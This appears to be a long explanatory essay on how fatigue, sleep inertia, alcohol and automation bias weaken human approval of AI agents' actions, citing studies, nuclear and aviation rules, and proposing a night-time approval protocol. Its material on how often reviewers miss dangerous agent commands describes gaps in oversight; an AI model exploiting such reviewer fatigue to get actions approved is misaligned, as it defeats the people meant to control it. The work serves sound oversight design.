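People can also follow a machine's advice even when correct information in front of them contradicts it. This is called automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on it that she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick and published with them in 1999. Eighty students used a flight simulation in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button as they passed points on a map, and respond when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that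 announced each event and told them what to do.

The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another six. The researchers had told the students that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

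The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in it doesn't explain why they obeyed it. Telling supervisors that agents make mistakes may therefore help less than one would hope, since these students already knew the aid could be wrong.

Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it. If every event matters equally, an operator should keep the aid. But if one of the events the aid gets wrong is the deletion of a database, five more correct responses to routine events don't make up for it.

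Supervisors can make both kinds of mistake in infrastructure work. They might follow a wrong instruction by approving a bigger disk because the agent recommends it, even though the graph beside the recommendation shows a faulty query. Or they might miss an unannounced event, such as a server failing without the agent mentioning it. The experiment is less informative about cases where the evidence isn't on the screen, and it was only a simulation with students, with no lives or data at risk.

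Confirmation became a habit for operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, which gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation describes one of these overdoses, in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after a few seconds, and its display wrongly indicated that it had given no dose. Its operators were used to frequent stops that harmed nobody, and they could resume by pressing one key, "P" for proceed. The operator pressed it four times, and the machine stopped again each time.

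The operators couldn't have detected the overdose by reading the display more carefully, because the display was wrong. The machine's repeated stops were the warning, but after months of harmless stops the operators had learned to ignore them. Supervisors can learn to ignore approval prompts in the same way if nearly all the prompts concern harmless commands.

### How many requests one person can review

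If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking her about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June, puts this idea into a formula. Let *n* be the number of requests a person has reviewed, and *C* the number she can review before she starts to get worse. The probability that she catches a bad action is then

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

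With *C* = 25, she catches every bad action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers her probability of catching a bad action by two percentage points, so it is 0.9 at the 30th request and 0.5 at the 50th. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had judged too dangerous to run without approval. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score. In the simulation, actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer and the rest run at once. A dangerous action can get through because its score is too low or because the reviewer is worn out when it reaches her. Lowering the threshold sends her more actions, so fewer dangerous ones skip review but more get past her because she is tired.

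| Requests before decline begins (*C*) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at that threshold | Dangerous actions that pass if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* = 25, the system is safest when the reviewer sees 80 of the 125 actions. Sending her the other 45 makes it less safe, because she has to read them even though most are harmless.

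Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people. The main result follows directly from the assumption, because a reviewer who never got tired would stop the greatest number of dangerous actions by reviewing every request. The simulation shows that more review can be harmful if people decline in roughly this way, but not whether they do or at which request the decline begins.

The experiments suggest that parts of the formula are wrong. Turan's formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad action at first, which the paper describes as optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, which fits the general idea that reviewers catch less as requests accumulate. The formula makes no allowance for rest, although Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour away from the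 dial. It also treats every request as equally tiring, whether the agent wants to restart a test server or migrate a database.

Turan's mix of actions is also unusual. Two-thirds of the 125 are dangerous because the paper concentrates on hard cases, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary work are harmless. A reviewer who saw every request might reach her limit before the first dangerous one arrived. If the decline is real, sending everything to a person could be even worse in practice than in the simulation.

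What counts as a bad action also depends partly on the reviewer. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real engineers also disagree, for example about whether an agent may install a new software package without asking. If a supervisor refuses the installation, one colleague may count that as catching a bad action and another as a false alarm.

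To learn its reviewers' limits, a team would have to record which requests they answered, in what order, and what happened afterwards. The records would also have to cover the conditions reviewers actually work in, since an on-call engineer may be short of sleep or have been drinking when a request arrives. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The rest would struggle to say how many requests they approve in a day, let alone how many of those they should have refused.

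## What do tiredness, sleep loss and alcohol do to a supervisor's judgement?

An engineer who says she is too tired to review a migration may have been awake for 20 hours, slept badly for two weeks, just woken up, or spent the day making difficult decisions. These conditions impair different abilities for different lengths of time, and people notice some of them more easily than others. Researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, in laboratories, with tasks much simpler than supervising an AI agent.

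### A long day awake

In *Development of Measures of Fatigue* (2000), Williamson, Feyer and colleagues gave 39 people eight tests under two conditions. Twenty were long-haul truck drivers, and most of the others worked elsewhere in road transport or in the Australian army. In one condition, they got up at about 5:45 am and stayed awake for 28 hours. In the other, they spent a morning drinking measured doses of alcohol until their blood alcohol concentration reached about 0.1%, twice Australia's legal limit for driving.

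One test was a version of Mackworth's dial with the skipping pointer. These are some of the average results:

| Measure | Sober | 0.05% alcohol | 0.1% alcohol | 13 hours awake | 18 hours awake | 22 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial: skips detected | 12.6 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Dial: false alarms | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Reaction time (milliseconds) | 489 | 534 | 566 | 495 | 521 | 540 |
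| Logical reasoning: correct answers | 23.2 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Williamson and colleagues estimated that on most tests, 17 to 19 hours awake had the same effect as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Dawson and Reid's earlier paper, *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), found that about 18 hours awake was equivalent on a test of hand-eye coordination.

The comparison between sleep loss and alcohol is easy to overstate. Each of Williamson and colleagues' estimates leaves out the participants whose performance never fell to the level they had reached after drinking. In the reaction test, only 42% of people missed as many signals during the hours analysed as they had at 0.05% alcohol. After 22 hours awake, people still reacted faster on average than at 0.1% alcohol, but they were slightly worse at watching the dial.

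Time of day also affected the results. Participants drank in the morning, but performance in the sleepless condition was worst in the middle of the night, when the body clock lowers alertness anyway. The comparison may still be reasonable for on-call work, because an engineer who has been awake for 20 hours is usually working at night too.

Performance on the logical reasoning and visual search tests barely changed with lost sleep. Williamson and colleagues suggest that people found these tests more interesting than watching a dial, but they note that earlier studies found that sleep loss impaired both. If their result is right, a tired engineer might review one alarming plan fairly well but still miss the bad request among fifty dull ones.

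But reasoning tests have fixed rules, while a failing production system may behave in ways nobody expects. Horne (2012), in *Working throughout the night*, argues that well-trained staff handle most critical decisions at night effectively because they have foreseen them, but that being awake for up to 24 hours can impair how they handle the unexpected. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes how researchers tried to explain why sleep loss seemed to do little harm to decisions in the laboratory but a lot outside it. They designed a task in which people had to learn from the results of their choices, as a surgeon does when a patient's vital signs change during an operation. A supervisor has to do the same when an agent's first repair makes matters worse.

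A supervisor also has to foresee problems before she approves anything. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik tested naval officers in a complex simulator exercise, once rested and once after a long period of too little sleep. Lack of sleep severely impaired their ability to anticipate important problems at the start of an operation. The exercise resembles reviewing a migration more than watching a dial does, because the officers had to work out what could go wrong without being told.

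The nearest evidence from software is *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018), in which 45 final-year computer science students in Italy had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin. Twenty-three of them had agreed to stay awake the night before. The researchers ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

Rested students passed 28.6% of the checks on average, compared with 14.4% for sleepless students. The second figure excludes eight students whose reaction tests did not clearly show that they had lost sleep, but including them raised it only to 15.1%. The sleepless students also did less recorded programming work and followed the prescribed method less often, but these differences could have been due to chance.

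The students chose whether to stay awake, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their grades and earlier coursework were similar. Six of the sleepless students recorded no programming activity, compared with one rested student, so some of the fall may be due to people who hardly started. Writing a program also takes more sustained effort than reviewing one. The study is good evidence that a sleepless night harms inexperienced programmers' work, but it doesn't show how many defects a professional would miss when reviewing an agent's work.

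### Two weeks of short nights

An engineer can also build up a sleep debt without staying up all night. A week on call might leave her with five or six hours in bed each night, and she would still go to work every morning.

In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how short nights affect performance. They randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, according to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a staff-scheduling company. Another 13 people went without sleep for three nights. During the day, everyone took tests of attention, working memory and mental arithmetic, with no caffeine and no other work to do.

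After two weeks, the people with six hours in bed each night had as many lapses of attention as people who had missed one whole night's sleep, and their working memory was about as poor. Those with four hours did as badly on the same tests as people who had missed two nights. The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The paper's abstract reports deficits equivalent to "up to 2 nights" without sleep for the two short-sleeping groups combined, so people sometimes wrongly attribute that figure to six-hour nights.

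The participants noticed only part of their decline in performance. Three nights without sleep raised sleepiness ratings by more than two points on a seven-point scale, whereas two weeks of short nights raised them by about one. Most of the smaller rise came early, and the ratings then levelled off while performance kept declining. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings, even though the four-hour group performed worse.

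These ratings measured how sleepy people felt, and someone who feels only mildly sleepy may still suspect that her work is suffering. Even so, the ratings suggest that an engineer near the end of two weeks of poor sleep may compare herself with the previous day, notice little difference and conclude that she has adapted.

Researchers disagree about whether the decline continues. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky and colleagues, 2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Only the three-hour group became steadily worse. The five- and seven-hour groups slowed and then levelled off, but their speed had not returned to normal after three nights with eight hours in bed. Either way, a free weekend may not be enough to recover from a week of interrupted nights.

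### The first minutes after waking

Sleep inertia is impaired thinking just after waking, and it can affect people who have had plenty of sleep. Adam Wertz, Kenneth Wright and colleagues measured it in nine healthy volunteers, who slept eight hours a night in a laboratory and added pairs of two-digit numbers after waking. University of Colorado Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation* reports that the volunteers did worse just after waking than after more than 24 hours awake.

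The impairment was worst in the first three minutes. The most severe effects had generally gone within ten minutes, but traces often lasted up to two hours. All nine participants had practised the sums hundreds of times, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result. The study was small, though, and an on-call engineer does much more than add numbers.

*Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance* describes a more realistic test, in which a fire alarm woke each participant twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. After each waking, they spent half an hour on "Fire Chief", a decision-making task. In the first three minutes after deep sleep, they performed at 51% of their normal level, and they stayed below normal for 12 minutes. The alarm evidently did not make them fully alert, though people tend to assume that an emergency will.

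Speed and attention can take longer to recover. In *Sleep inertia during a simulated 6-h on/6-h off fixed split duty schedule*, participants slept in two periods each day and took reaction and symbol-matching tests 2, 17, 32 and 47 minutes after waking. They did worse throughout those 47 minutes than at other times. Their sleep inertia was worse after waking at 2 am or 8 am than after waking in the afternoon or evening.

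### A day of decisions

"Decision fatigue" is the idea that making many choices leaves people less able to make the next one well. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the effects of sleep loss, though it could explain careless approvals late in the afternoon.

The most famous study of decision fatigue, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier option of leaving a prisoner in jail.

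Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come at the end of a session, and they were less likely to succeed whenever their cases were heard. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would hear mostly unsuccessful ones at the end of each session. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the apparent decline even if the judges never became tired.

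A broader theory, called ego depletion, holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that people use up. Many small experiments seemed to support it. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues then tested it on 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, and reported in 2016 that the effect was close to zero. In 2021, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues reported another test, using different tasks, with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. They found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no effect.

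These experiments used short tasks, so they don't rule out mental exhaustion after ten hours of difficult work. There is also separate and better evidence that attention declines during long, monotonous watching. But the parole study doesn't justify a company in concluding that its engineers make poor decisions before lunch. Nor does it show which mistake to expect from a tired supervisor, whose easiest option is usually to approve, because the easiest option for a tired judge was to refuse.

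### Alcohol and the next day

Alcohol impaired performance on every test that Williamson and colleagues gave, including the two that sleep loss had barely affected. At a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, people gave about 14% fewer correct answers in the logical reasoning test and answered slightly faster than when sober. The speed may only reflect practice, since they also got faster during the daytime hours of the sleep-deprivation condition, when they were sober. But a supervisor affected in this way would be hard to identify from her response times, because she would make more mistakes while answering as quickly as usual.

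The effects were smaller at 0.05%. People detected about 14% fewer skips on the dial and reacted 9% more slowly, and the average number of signals they missed in the reaction test rose from 0.4 to 1.2. The tests didn't measure willingness to take risks or the ability to notice one's own mistakes, so we can't tell from them whether an engineer who has been drinking would attempt a risky repair that she would otherwise refuse.

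Alcohol affects people more when they are short of sleep. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* describes an experiment in which people drank either 0.4 or 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. The smaller dose made people as drowsy as the larger one if they had spent only five hours in bed on each of the previous five nights. In a driving simulation at a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%, people who had spent four hours in bed did significantly worse than those who had spent eight. Two glasses of wine that would hardly affect a rested engineer could therefore impair one who has slept too little during a week on call.

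The effects can also last after the body has cleared the alcohol. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* reports a study of young pilots who drank in the evening until their blood alcohol was between 0.10% and 0.12%. More than 14 hours later it was back to zero, but they flew worse in a simulator than they did after a placebo. Disturbed sleep may explain part of this. The pilots had drunk heavily, so the study is weak evidence about the morning after a single beer, but it shows that someone can pass a breath test and still be impaired.

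### A repair at three in the morning

Suppose an engineer got up at 7 am, went to bed at 1 am and has been asleep for two hours when her phone wakes her. The shop has stopped taking orders. An agent has found that the order database is failing and asks for permission to switch to a spare copy. According to the request, the spare copy is healthy and was last updated at 02:19. It is now 02:59, so switching would lose 40 minutes of orders.

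To make a good decision, she has to notice the time, do the subtraction and realise what it means. She then has to weigh losing those orders against keeping the shop closed while someone tries to recover them. If the agent reports something new while she is thinking, she may have to change her mind. She also has to be willing to refuse a proposal that would let her go back to sleep.

| What the approval requires | Closest evidence | How long the impairment lasted |
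|---|---|---|
| Working out how far behind the copy is | Adding two-digit numbers after waking | Worst for 3 minutes, mostly gone by 10, with traces for up to 2 hours |
| Choosing a response as the incident develops | The Fire Chief task after a fire alarm | 12 minutes after deep sleep |
| Reading quickly and attentively | Reaction and symbol-matching tests after waking | Still present after 47 minutes |
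| Foreseeing the lost orders | Naval officers short of sleep | Not measured after waking |
| Refusing the agent's proposal | No direct evidence | Unknown |

She was probably worse off than the volunteers who added numbers, because they had slept for eight hours and she had slept for only two, after 18 hours awake. The alarm may well also have woken her from deep sleep, which is most common early in the night. But she knows the system, and if she was expecting a call she may have woken more easily. *Duration of sleep inertia*, a review for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), lists anticipating stress among nine possible ways to reduce sleep inertia. It describes short naps, light and caffeine as more promising, but found no studies that had tested any of the nine in an aircraft.

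Her catch rate can't be worked out from these results. Performing at 51% in a firefighting task doesn't mean that she would stop 51% as many bad repairs as usual. The addition test suggests that she could easily get the subtraction wrong or not attempt it, but the two tasks are different. Concluding that she would approve the switch is even less certain, since a groggy person might just as easily press nothing and leave the shop closed.

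If she answers within five minutes, as an on-call team might expect, she will decide at a time when people's abilities were at or near their worst in all the experiments. But if the shop loses $100 a minute, waiting 12 minutes costs $1,200. If there is a 1% chance that the repair is wrong, and a wrong repair would cost $500,000, waiting pays for itself only if it raises her chance of catching a bad repair by at least 24 percentage points. That is plausible if her judgement is at half its usual level, but nobody has measured how quickly a supervisor's catch rate recovers.

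### Judging one's own fitness

The engineer first has to judge whether she is fit to make a decision. Usually nobody else is awake to tell her, and the agent receives only her answer.

People can partly tell when they are impaired. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, volunteers used a driving simulator when rested, when sleep-deprived and after drinking, and those who felt more impaired tended to drive worse. One of Fucci and colleagues' sleepless students reported doubting code that would normally have been easy to understand. An engineer who had such doubts might ask for help, or at least read the plan again.

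The drivers felt equally impaired by alcohol and by lack of sleep, but lack of sleep slowed their braking and lane changing by 0.63 seconds in total, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol. After drinking coffee, the sleep-deprived drivers felt less impaired even though their driving had deteriorated further. Coffee may likewise make a tired engineer feel ready to review an agent's request when she is not.

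How tired people feel is also an unreliable guide to how impaired they are after drinking. Williamson and colleagues' participants rated their tiredness at 45 out of 100 when their blood alcohol was 0.1% and at 75 after 22 hours awake, but they were about equally bad at watching the dial in both conditions. A supervisor who went by how tired she felt would be more likely to ask for a replacement after the sleepless night, although she might need one just as much after drinking.

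An engineer who has just woken has the least evidence for judging her own alertness. She was asleep ten minutes earlier, so she has no recent thinking to compare with, and she has to assess herself with the same impaired judgement she would use on the database. If she admitted she was unfit, she would probably have to wake a colleague, who would be no more alert at first. That gives her a reason to believe she is fine, and she may approve the switch before she is awake enough to question it.

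## What should happen when the supervisor may be unfit?

US nuclear plants and airlines ask people whether they are fit to work, and federal rules also limit their hours and alcohol use, however alert they feel. These rules don't cover on-call engineers at software companies, so those companies must decide what happens when the only person who can approve a repair has just woken up or has been drinking.

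### Limits on hours and alcohol

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear plants, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots. These are their main limits:

| | Nuclear workers with safety or security duties | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time on duty | 16 hours in any 24, and 26 in any 48 | 9 to 14 hours, depending on the starting time and number of flights |
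| Rest between duties | Usually 10 hours | 10 hours, including a chance of 8 hours' unbroken sleep |
| Limit over weeks | 72 hours in any 7 days, plus either minimum days off or an average of at most 54 hours a week | 100 hours of flying in any 28 days |
| Alcohol before duty | None for 5 hours | None for 8 hours |
| Blood alcohol | Below 0.04%, with stricter limits after an hour at work | Below 0.04% |

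The limits on nuclear workers' hours and pilots' flying hours come from *§ 26.205 Work hours* and *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*, respectively, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Pilots' duty limits are strictest at night. An FAA table reproduced by the pilots' union ALPA allows nine hours on duty for a pilot who starts between midnight and 4 am, and up to 14 for one who starts between 7 am and noon.

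The rules for pilots and nuclear plants would treat an engineer woken at three in the morning very differently. A pilot's rest must include an eight-hour opportunity for uninterrupted sleep, according to a document from the law firm Hogan Lovells, so a phone call at night could mean the rest no longer meets the rule. A nuclear plant may ignore unscheduled work done off site, such as giving technical help by phone from home, if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in one break. An engineer approving a database migration from her bed would need perhaps five minutes, so a software company that copied the nuclear limits would have to drop this exception to cover the approvals it was most worried about.

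Under the eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments*, plants may not conclude that someone is fit just because they have stayed within the limits on working hours. According to an FAA letter, airlines and pilots share responsibility for fitness, and pilots must sign a statement before each flight that they are fit. Self-assessment has a limited role, however. Pilots must report feeling exhausted even after five hours, but they can't justify continuing after 14 hours by saying they feel fine.

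Alcohol rules work in a similar way. The eCFR's *§ 91.17 Alcohol or drugs* bars pilots from flying within eight hours of a drink, with 0.04% blood alcohol or more, or while under the influence at any level. The nuclear rules describe five hours without alcohol as a necessary minimum that "may not be sufficient". Under the NRC's *§ 26.103 Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol*, the 0.04% threshold for a positive test falls to 0.03% after an hour at work and 0.02% after two. This is probably because the body clears alcohol over time, so a low reading later in a shift suggests a higher one at the start. These limits still miss some impairment, because heavy drinking can affect pilots even after the alcohol has left their blood.

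The nuclear rule for people called in unexpectedly is probably the most useful model for on-call work. Under the eCFR's *§ 26.27 Written policy and procedures*, they must state whether they consider themselves fit and whether they have drunk alcohol in the past five hours. If they have, the plant must check their fitness with a breath test or by other means. Someone who may be impaired can do the work only if an emergency requires it and special controls are in place. The plant may not punish people for drinking before an unscheduled call, so they have less reason to lie.

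An engineer on the rota knows she might be called, so her employer can reasonably ask her not to drink during her shift. The colleague the agent phones when she doesn't answer hasn't agreed to that, and needs the same protection as the nuclear worker. If the engineer on the rota does drink, she should still be able to decline an approval that night without penalty. If she could lose her job for admitting to two glasses of wine, she may approve the migration to avoid having to admit it.

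It is harder to establish whether limits on hours prevent accidents. Plants must review their workers' hours and performance every year, but these reviews don't show what would have happened without the limits. Randomised trials in hospitals provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) found that junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on one with shorter shifts. But *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2016) found that patients did no worse when hospitals relaxed limits on shift length and kept the weekly maximum.

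One possible explanation is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, which cause errors of their own. Another is that colleagues in a hospital catch many of a tired doctor's mistakes before they harm anyone. An engineer working alone with an agent at night has no such colleagues, so limits on shift length may matter more for her than the surgical trial suggests.

### How much on-call work is too much

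Google's *On-Call* sets a target that site reliability engineers handle at most two incidents per on-call shift and spend at least half their working time on projects. Singla (2019) summarises Google's original book on site reliability engineering in *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts*. According to this summary, an incident takes about six hours to deal with, including follow-up work such as fixing bugs, so two fill a 12-hour shift. Google also pays for on-call work but caps the payment, which discourages engineers from taking on too much of it.

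Google's *Being On-Call* recommends splitting a team between distant sites so that each covers its own daytime, an arrangement called "follow the sun". This avoids night shifts, but the sites have to spend time coordinating. The arrangement is easier for Google than for the online shop, which may have only three engineers, all in one city.

These limits reflect one large company's experience, and nobody appears to have tested them in an experiment. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Andrew Widdowson, an engineer at the company, describes the limit on incidents and cautions that its approach isn't necessarily right for everyone.

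Targets for the number of incidents per night are poorly suited to work done by agents. An agent that does most of a repair itself might reduce six hours of work to one but ask the engineer for permission 40 times, and her employer would still record a single incident. Two incidents in a night also stay within the target even if they wake her at 1 am and again at 4 am. A company using agents should therefore also count how often it wakes the engineer and how many decisions it asks her to make, and give her the next night off after a bad night.

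Long on-call shifts make this worse. Barry (2023), in a conference talk, says that shifts of seven full days are common and advises splitting the week. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise fatigue. Rotation seems safer to rely on than training, because people who sleep too little for days notice only part of their decline.

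### Adding a second approver

A company could require two people to approve anything dangerous. Suppose each catches 60% of bad actions, independently of the other. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%.

The gain depends on that independence. Suppose instead that both people read only the agent's summary, and that 40% of bad actions look harmless in it. Both catch the same remaining 60%, so the second approver adds nothing, however conscientious she is.

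Two people may each read a plan less carefully if they assume that the other will read it properly. If that lowers their individual catch rates from 60% to 35%, together they catch 1 − 0.65 × 0.65 = 58%, slightly less than the 60% that one person would catch knowing that nobody else was checking.

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found too little good evidence to conclude that this reduces errors or harm. One reason may be that the checks are seldom independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Where the hospital required two nurses to check, over 90% of the checks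 were "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence her answer, such as the calculated dose. Double-checking in these cases had no reliable association with fewer errors.

A simulation gave more encouraging results. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018), all the nurses who double-checked caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. The trial was small, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger, and nurses may check more carefully in a simulation than on a busy ward. Still, it suggests that a second person can help if both people do the check.

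For a database migration, an independent check would require the second engineer to examine the plan and the graphs herself. Neither engineer should hear the other's opinion until both have decided. Two people just woken by the same alert are both likely to be slow, so the second approver should also be someone who was already awake and has slept properly.

### A protocol for the night

A company can use these ideas to decide in daylight what may happen at night. For the online shop, the protocol might look like this:

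| Situation | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reversible step would stabilise the system | The agent acts alone and reports it | Restarting one of ten web servers; adding a server; pausing orders and showing customers a notice |
| The job can safely wait | It waits until morning | Deleting duplicate servers; cutting the cloud bill; enlarging a disk that won't fill overnight |
| The step is urgent and hard to reverse | A rested second person must approve it too | Restoring a backup over a damaged database; switching to a spare copy that is 40 minutes behind |
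| Nobody answers | The agent calls the next person on the list and keeps to reversible steps | Keeping orders paused and saving a copy of the damaged data |

Pausing orders is easy to reverse but affects every customer, so the managers have to authorise it beforehand and say when it applies. The woken engineer can still refuse a request or stop the agent at any time, but her approval alone isn't enough for urgent steps that are hard to reverse. Her main job in the first few minutes is to check that the system is stable and reach the second person, neither of which requires much judgement.

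The agent should never treat silence as approval, because people who don't answer are usually asleep. But refusing to act can also cause damage, for instance if a disk keeps filling until the database stops. Managers can decide foreseeable cases in advance. They might allow the agent to switch to the database's spare copy if nobody has answered for 30 minutes and the copy is less than five minutes behind. Someone fit to decide has then already accepted that up to five minutes of orders may be lost.

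One objection to waiting is that it prolongs the outage. Suppose the agent proposes restoring a backup and, as in the earlier example of a repair at three in the morning, the outage costs $100 a minute and there is a 1% chance of a $500,000 mistake. The newly woken engineer would catch 20% of wrong restorations, and a rested colleague would catch 80%. A reversible step, such as collecting orders in a queue, could cut the loss to $20 a minute. These figures are invented, and the costs cover only the time before the decision and the risk of a wrong restoration.

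| Who decides | Delay | Expected cost without stabilising | Expected cost after stabilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly woken engineer | 5 minutes | $4,500 | $4,100 |
| Rested colleague | 30 minutes | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Rested engineer in the morning | 5 hours | $31,000 | $7,000 |

If the newly woken engineer decides, the expected loss from wrong restorations is 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $4,000, compared with $1,000 if the colleague does. Waiting for the colleague takes 25 minutes longer, so it saves money only if the outage costs less than $3,000 ÷ 25 = $120 a minute. Waiting is therefore clearly better with the queue, but the case for it is marginal without the queue, and a larger shop without one should decide at once. Most of the protocol's benefit in this example comes from letting the agent first reduce the cost of the outage.

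The objection holds when repairs are reliable. If the chance of a wrong restoration were 0.1%, the colleague would save only $300, which is less than the cost of waiting for her even with the queue running. Waiting until morning is worse than deciding immediately in both columns, so a company can't replace the second approver with a rule against dangerous actions before 8 am. The comparison also omits the cost of keeping a rested colleague available, which a company with few incidents may find hard to justify.

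### Working alone

Someone who runs a system alone, as Alexey Grigorev runs his course platform, has no colleague to call, but they can set limits while they are fit that will bind them later. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. In the evening, for example, the person might remove their own permission to delete databases and set a delay before they can restore it. They should be able to tighten their limits immediately but loosen them only after the delay.

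The right length of delay depends on what might be wrong with her. Sleep inertia fades, so a short pause can help. Suppose that after half an hour awake she would catch 60% of wrong restorations. With the queue running, the expected cost would be $2,600, made up of $600 for the delay and $2,000 for the remaining risk. That is less than the $4,100 for deciding straight away or the $7,000 for waiting until morning.

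On a night when the supervisor plans to drink or expects to be up late, she needs a limit that lasts until after she has slept. Half an hour won't make her sober, and it won't help if she has been awake for 22 hours. A fixed 12-hour delay might run out while she is still awake and even more tired, so a set time the next day is better. She has to switch the limit on before the first drink, because afterwards she may think she doesn't need it.

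It is debatable whether such a limit protects her decision rights or overrides them. The engineer at 3 am is the same person who set the limit, she will bear the loss if the shop stays closed, and she now knows things about the incident that she didn't know in the evening, so it isn't obvious why her earlier decision should prevail. If she is thinking clearly, the limit stops her from saving her own business.

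On the other hand, she made a real decision in the evening, when she had time to think and wasn't eager to get back to bed. She chose which actions to block and for how long. If the limit covers only actions she can't undo, she loses one option for a few hours and keeps control of everything else. Such a limit seems to protect her authority more than it restricts it, provided she can change it freely when she is fit.

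She also needs a way to make exceptions for emergencies she didn't foresee, and the nuclear rules offer a model. According to the eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions*, a plant may let someone exceed the hour limits only if a manager determines that safety or security requires it and a trained supervisor assesses the person face to face. The assessment must take place within the four hours before the extra work and cover at least the past 14 days of work history. NRC guidance adds that the supervisor must predict whether the person will become too tired during the work, which would also be sensible before a long migration.

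The hour limits don't apply in a declared emergency. If someone working alone could declare an emergency herself, she would effectively have no limit, because a failing database at 3 am always feels like an emergency. She could instead give a friend or contractor the power to lift the limit early. That person needn't understand the database as well as she does, but has to be sober, awake and willing to ask why the work can't wait.

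### Who may declare someone unfit

When an employer owns the system, it has delegated to the engineer the power to approve changes. Withdrawing that power for a night doesn't override a personal right, though it could still be unfair or humiliating.

The easiest case is an engineer who says she is unfit. The company should accept this without argument and find someone else. An FAA letter confirms that a fatigued captain may give up command and let a rested first officer fly in the captain's place. The NRC's *§ 26.209 Self-declarations* covers nuclear workers who are exceeding the hour limits under a waiver. If one of them declares that she is too tired, the plant must stop her work immediately or, if other rules require her to continue, arrange a replacement. She then gets at least 10 hours off before returning to those duties.

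Deciding what to do is harder when the supervisor insists that she is fine. Nuclear workers must report concerns about a colleague to designated staff, but the person who noticed the impaired alertness may not carry out the fatigue assessment. This separation protects against both grudges and honest mistakes. The assessor may ask for only the personal information needed to judge recent tiredness, built-up tiredness and the effect of the time of day.

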